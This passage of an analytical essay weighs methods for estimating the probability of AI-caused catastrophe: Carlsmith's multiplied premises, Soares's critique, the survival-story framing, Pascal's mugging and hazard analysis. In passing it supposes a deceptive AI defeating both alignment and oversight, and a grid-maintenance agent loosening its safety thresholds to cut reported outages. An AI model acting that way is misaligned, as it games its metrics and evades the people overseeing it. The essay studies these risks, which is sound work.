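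Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology will destroy the entire future of the human species. He set no deadline this time, so the figure isn't a direct update of his estimate for 2070.

The same essay discusses an argument that most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey the document in which their developers describe how they should behave. In one version, it is easy to write a rule against taking over the world, and the hard part is getting an AI to follow any rule. In another, it is also hard to write a rule that holds up under extreme optimisation, but developers are on course to fail to get AIs to obey before that matters. Carlsmith finds the first version more convincing and gives both some weight. If either is right, the smile story illustrates the less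 likely kind of failure, because Bostrom's machine does exactly what its instructions say.

### Whether multiplying many premises makes the total too low

Soares thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low, and partly blames the method of multiplying the probabilities of several premises. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%, which gives 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of premises.

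The underlying mistake is failing to update on the earlier premises. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world is equally likely to be reckless or careful. In a reckless world, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, and in a careful one, each has a 10% chance. Anyone who looks at the premises separately gives each a 50% chance and multiplies to get a 12.5% chance that all three are true. But if the first premise is true, the world is probably reckless, so the second now has an 82% chance. If that is true too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct probability that all three are true is 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

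Carlsmith had anticipated the objection in his report, where he warned that people may underestimate how closely the premises are connected, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. But he thinks a short argument can hide necessary steps. In his reply to Soares, his example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who judged this as a single premise would probably overestimate its chances. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: the systems arrive, alignment is a real problem, and we fail to deal with it.

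Carlsmith's three-premise version is a weak test of whether the number of steps drives the result. If it did, cutting the steps from six to three should have raised the estimate a lot, but it stayed near 5%. The test is weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3% when he assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and later thought 4% was more accurate. His estimate isn't independent evidence about the method either, because he used the same list of premises.

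Soares also suggests dividing *survival* into necessary steps. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Purely as an illustration, he assigns these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that we might survive even if some of these are missing. If there is a 20% chance of surviving when at least one is missing, the total rises to 38%.

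Most of their disagreement is about the probabilities rather than the method. For the three-premise version, Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which comes to 77%. If we put his figures into Carlsmith's calculation one at a time, leaving the other premises unchanged, the figure for whether the systems arrive raises the total to 6%, the one for the difficulty of alignment to 12%, and the one for whether misaligned systems would then disempower humanity to 22%. The two authors differ most about the last premise, which covers how much the systems could do and whether anyone would stop them, and the perverse instantiation examples provide almost no evidence about either.

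Soares expects few AI failures to cause a trillion dollars of damage without going on to kill everyone. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets, as he thinks it did with Covid. Carlsmith replies that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before anyone brought it under control could lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Carlsmith has some sympathy with Soares's first point, though, and said he was thinking of revising his fifth premise to reflect a closer connection with the fourth.

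An estimate can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the probabilities of two routes that both begin with the arrival of transformative AI and an AI takeover. In one, the AI is badly aligned, and in the other it is well aligned but people can't correct it. If every step has a 50% chance, the first route has a probability of 12.5% and the second adds 6.25%.

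The structure of a model can affect a probability estimate more than the evidence that goes into it. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* attributes a modest part of the rise in its estimate to new evidence, and most of it to dropping a method that had cut the initial figure by more than a factor of ten. An estimate this sensitive to method is less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

### Starting from survival

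In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) start from the ways humanity could survive. Their case for danger rests on two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of four survival stories, one of these premises is false, and each story faces its own difficulty.

| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
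|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. | Rapid recent progress, with a lot of money and talent behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research. | Every country would have to agree, and each gains by continuing. |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that prevent them from destroying us. | Competition for resources, and our own plans to control AI, give them reasons for conflict. |
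| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. | More powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards. |

They compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, a standard model in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only if a hazard passes through every slice. Destruction therefore requires all four stories to fail, and its probability is a product, as in Carlsmith's calculation.

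Framing can have a large effect on the probabilities people choose. A reader who doubts each of four survival stories might give each a 20% chance of working if the others fail, which makes the probability of destruction 0.8⁴, or 41%. A reader who doubts each step towards destruction might instead give each story a 20% chance of failing if the others fail, which makes it 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Both readers are sceptical of the claims presented to them, but their answers differ by a factor of 256.

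Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, who must explain how humanity will survive. They argue that an optimist could rule out significant risk only by being unreasonably confident in these survival stories. If the stories fail independently, an optimist who wants a risk below 1% has to give each one about a 68% chance, or a single story 99%. Whether that much confidence is unreasonable depends on the story. The burden falls on the optimist only if there is already good reason to believe the second premise, that powerful AI would otherwise destroy us, and showing that it could destroy us is not enough.

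The calculation also depends on whether the slices fail independently, the question in the title of *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective: Independent Safety Mechanisms or Shared Failures?* (2025). If alignment and oversight each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. If the same deceptive system defeats both, they could fail together up to 10% of the time.

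These estimates aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count it as destruction if people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. In their scheme, the smile example bears on only one of the four slices, alignment. It refutes the simplest version of the alignment story, in which a goal is safe because it sounds harmless.

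### Plausibility and large stakes

In *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) advise readers to treat these arguments as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". They use King Midas and the golem stories to explain why designers might find misaligned behaviour hard to foresee, then discuss how training can produce it. They also recommend paying more attention to the goals future systems are most likely to have. This is a sensible use of the stories, but showing that a danger is plausible takes some reason to expect it as well as evidence that it is possible.

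They note that some theorists think catastrophe unlikely but still worth taking seriously, since even a small chance of disaster deserves study and, if possible, reduction. The usual argument for this uses expected value. A precaution is worthwhile if

(reduction in the probability of disaster) × (loss if it happens) > cost of the precaution.

With about eight billion people alive, a precaution that lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9% saves eight million lives on average, which would justify a very large expense. But if the risk is one in a trillion and the precaution removes a tenth of that risk, it saves less than a thousandth of one life on average. When the stakes are larger, a smaller probability is enough to justify acting, but we still need an estimate of that probability, and an example alone doesn't provide one.

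The formula also uses the *change* in risk, which could be an increase. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith supports efforts to slow AI when safety requires it, but warns that they could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian regimes. In one example, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it rushes to build superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is holding back, rushing therefore adds 40 percentage points of risk, which could easily outweigh the advantage of winning. That conclusion requires a probability for each course of action, and a story about one machine doesn't provide any.

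He also recommends "building the brakes", that is, preparing now for a slowdown in case stronger evidence of danger arrives. Weaker evidence can justify preparing because it is usually less burdensome than stopping. But he explicitly assumes that his readers already take loss of control seriously.

### Pascal's mugging

If large stakes can make up for a small probability, somebody can always invent stakes large enough. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it worth believing in God. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him double its contents the next day. Pascal doubts it, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers, the mugger can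 promise more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth, and handing over the wallet then has a higher expected value than keeping it.

A disaster story with no probability attached can be matched by another that supports the opposite policy. If the mere possibility of a smile-maximiser were a reason to stop AI research, the mere possibility of a plague that only advanced AI could cure would be a reason to speed it up. We can't choose between these policies without knowing which outcome is more likely, so a bare possibility is not enough to justify either one.

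The Pascal's mugging objection has much less force against Carlsmith. He claims a risk of at least several per cent, and people routinely insure their houses against much smaller risks. Someone who thinks his figure is far too high should say which premise is wrong, because calling the argument a mugging assumes that the probability is tiny.

The comparison fits better when the argument relies on the number of people who might live in the future, because that number can be made large enough to offset almost any small probability. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* objects that nobody can credibly forecast a policy's effects over billions of years. Even in housing policy, which researchers have studied closely, experts disagree about effects over the next twenty or thirty years. This is a good reason to distrust calculations about the far future, but the argument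 also applies to the eight billion people alive now, and for them it still depends on the size of the probability.

### Listing hazards before estimating rates

Engineers routinely work with examples of failure before anyone has estimated their probability. In the chemical industry, a team often reviews a plant's design one part at a time, applying guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pipe that carries coolant, "no flow" might mean that the pump has failed and the reactor could overheat. The team writes down the cause, the consequence and any existing safeguard. Estimates of rates come only later. If the pump fails once in ten years and the emergency shutdown fails one time in 100, the reactor should overheat about once in 1,000 years.

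*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries for companies that are trying to build general AI. We could apply one of them to an agent that maintains an electricity grid by pairing the word "less" with "outages" and asking what besides better maintenance could lower the outage count. For example, the agent could loosen the safety thresholds. Even without knowing how likely this is, the team can ask whether the agent needs to be able to change the thresholds, and lock them if it doesn't.

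In this kind of analysis, an example with no probability is a list entry whose probability column is still empty. It belongs on the list if the consequence would be serious and nobody has ruled it out for the system in question. The entry justifies an investigation and perhaps an inexpensive safeguard, but a decision to abandon the plant should wait until somebody has estimated the probability, at least roughly. The promise made by Pascal's mugger could also be listed, but the team would soon remove it because they would find no mechanism by which he could keep it.

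The method works best when engineers know what each part does, so a team can't apply it to a large neural network as they would to a set of pipes. The choice of entries is also partly a matter of taste. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that broad overviews of these risks select and categorise them fairly subjectively. A long list may therefore reflect its writers' imagination more than the system's danger.

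Keeping the size of a disaster separate from its cause also helps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis, argues that extinction must be analyzed separately from other catastrophes. A team might find it quite likely that an agent will loosen a safety threshold, and still have to estimate the rate of each of the several further steps from a blackout to human extinction.
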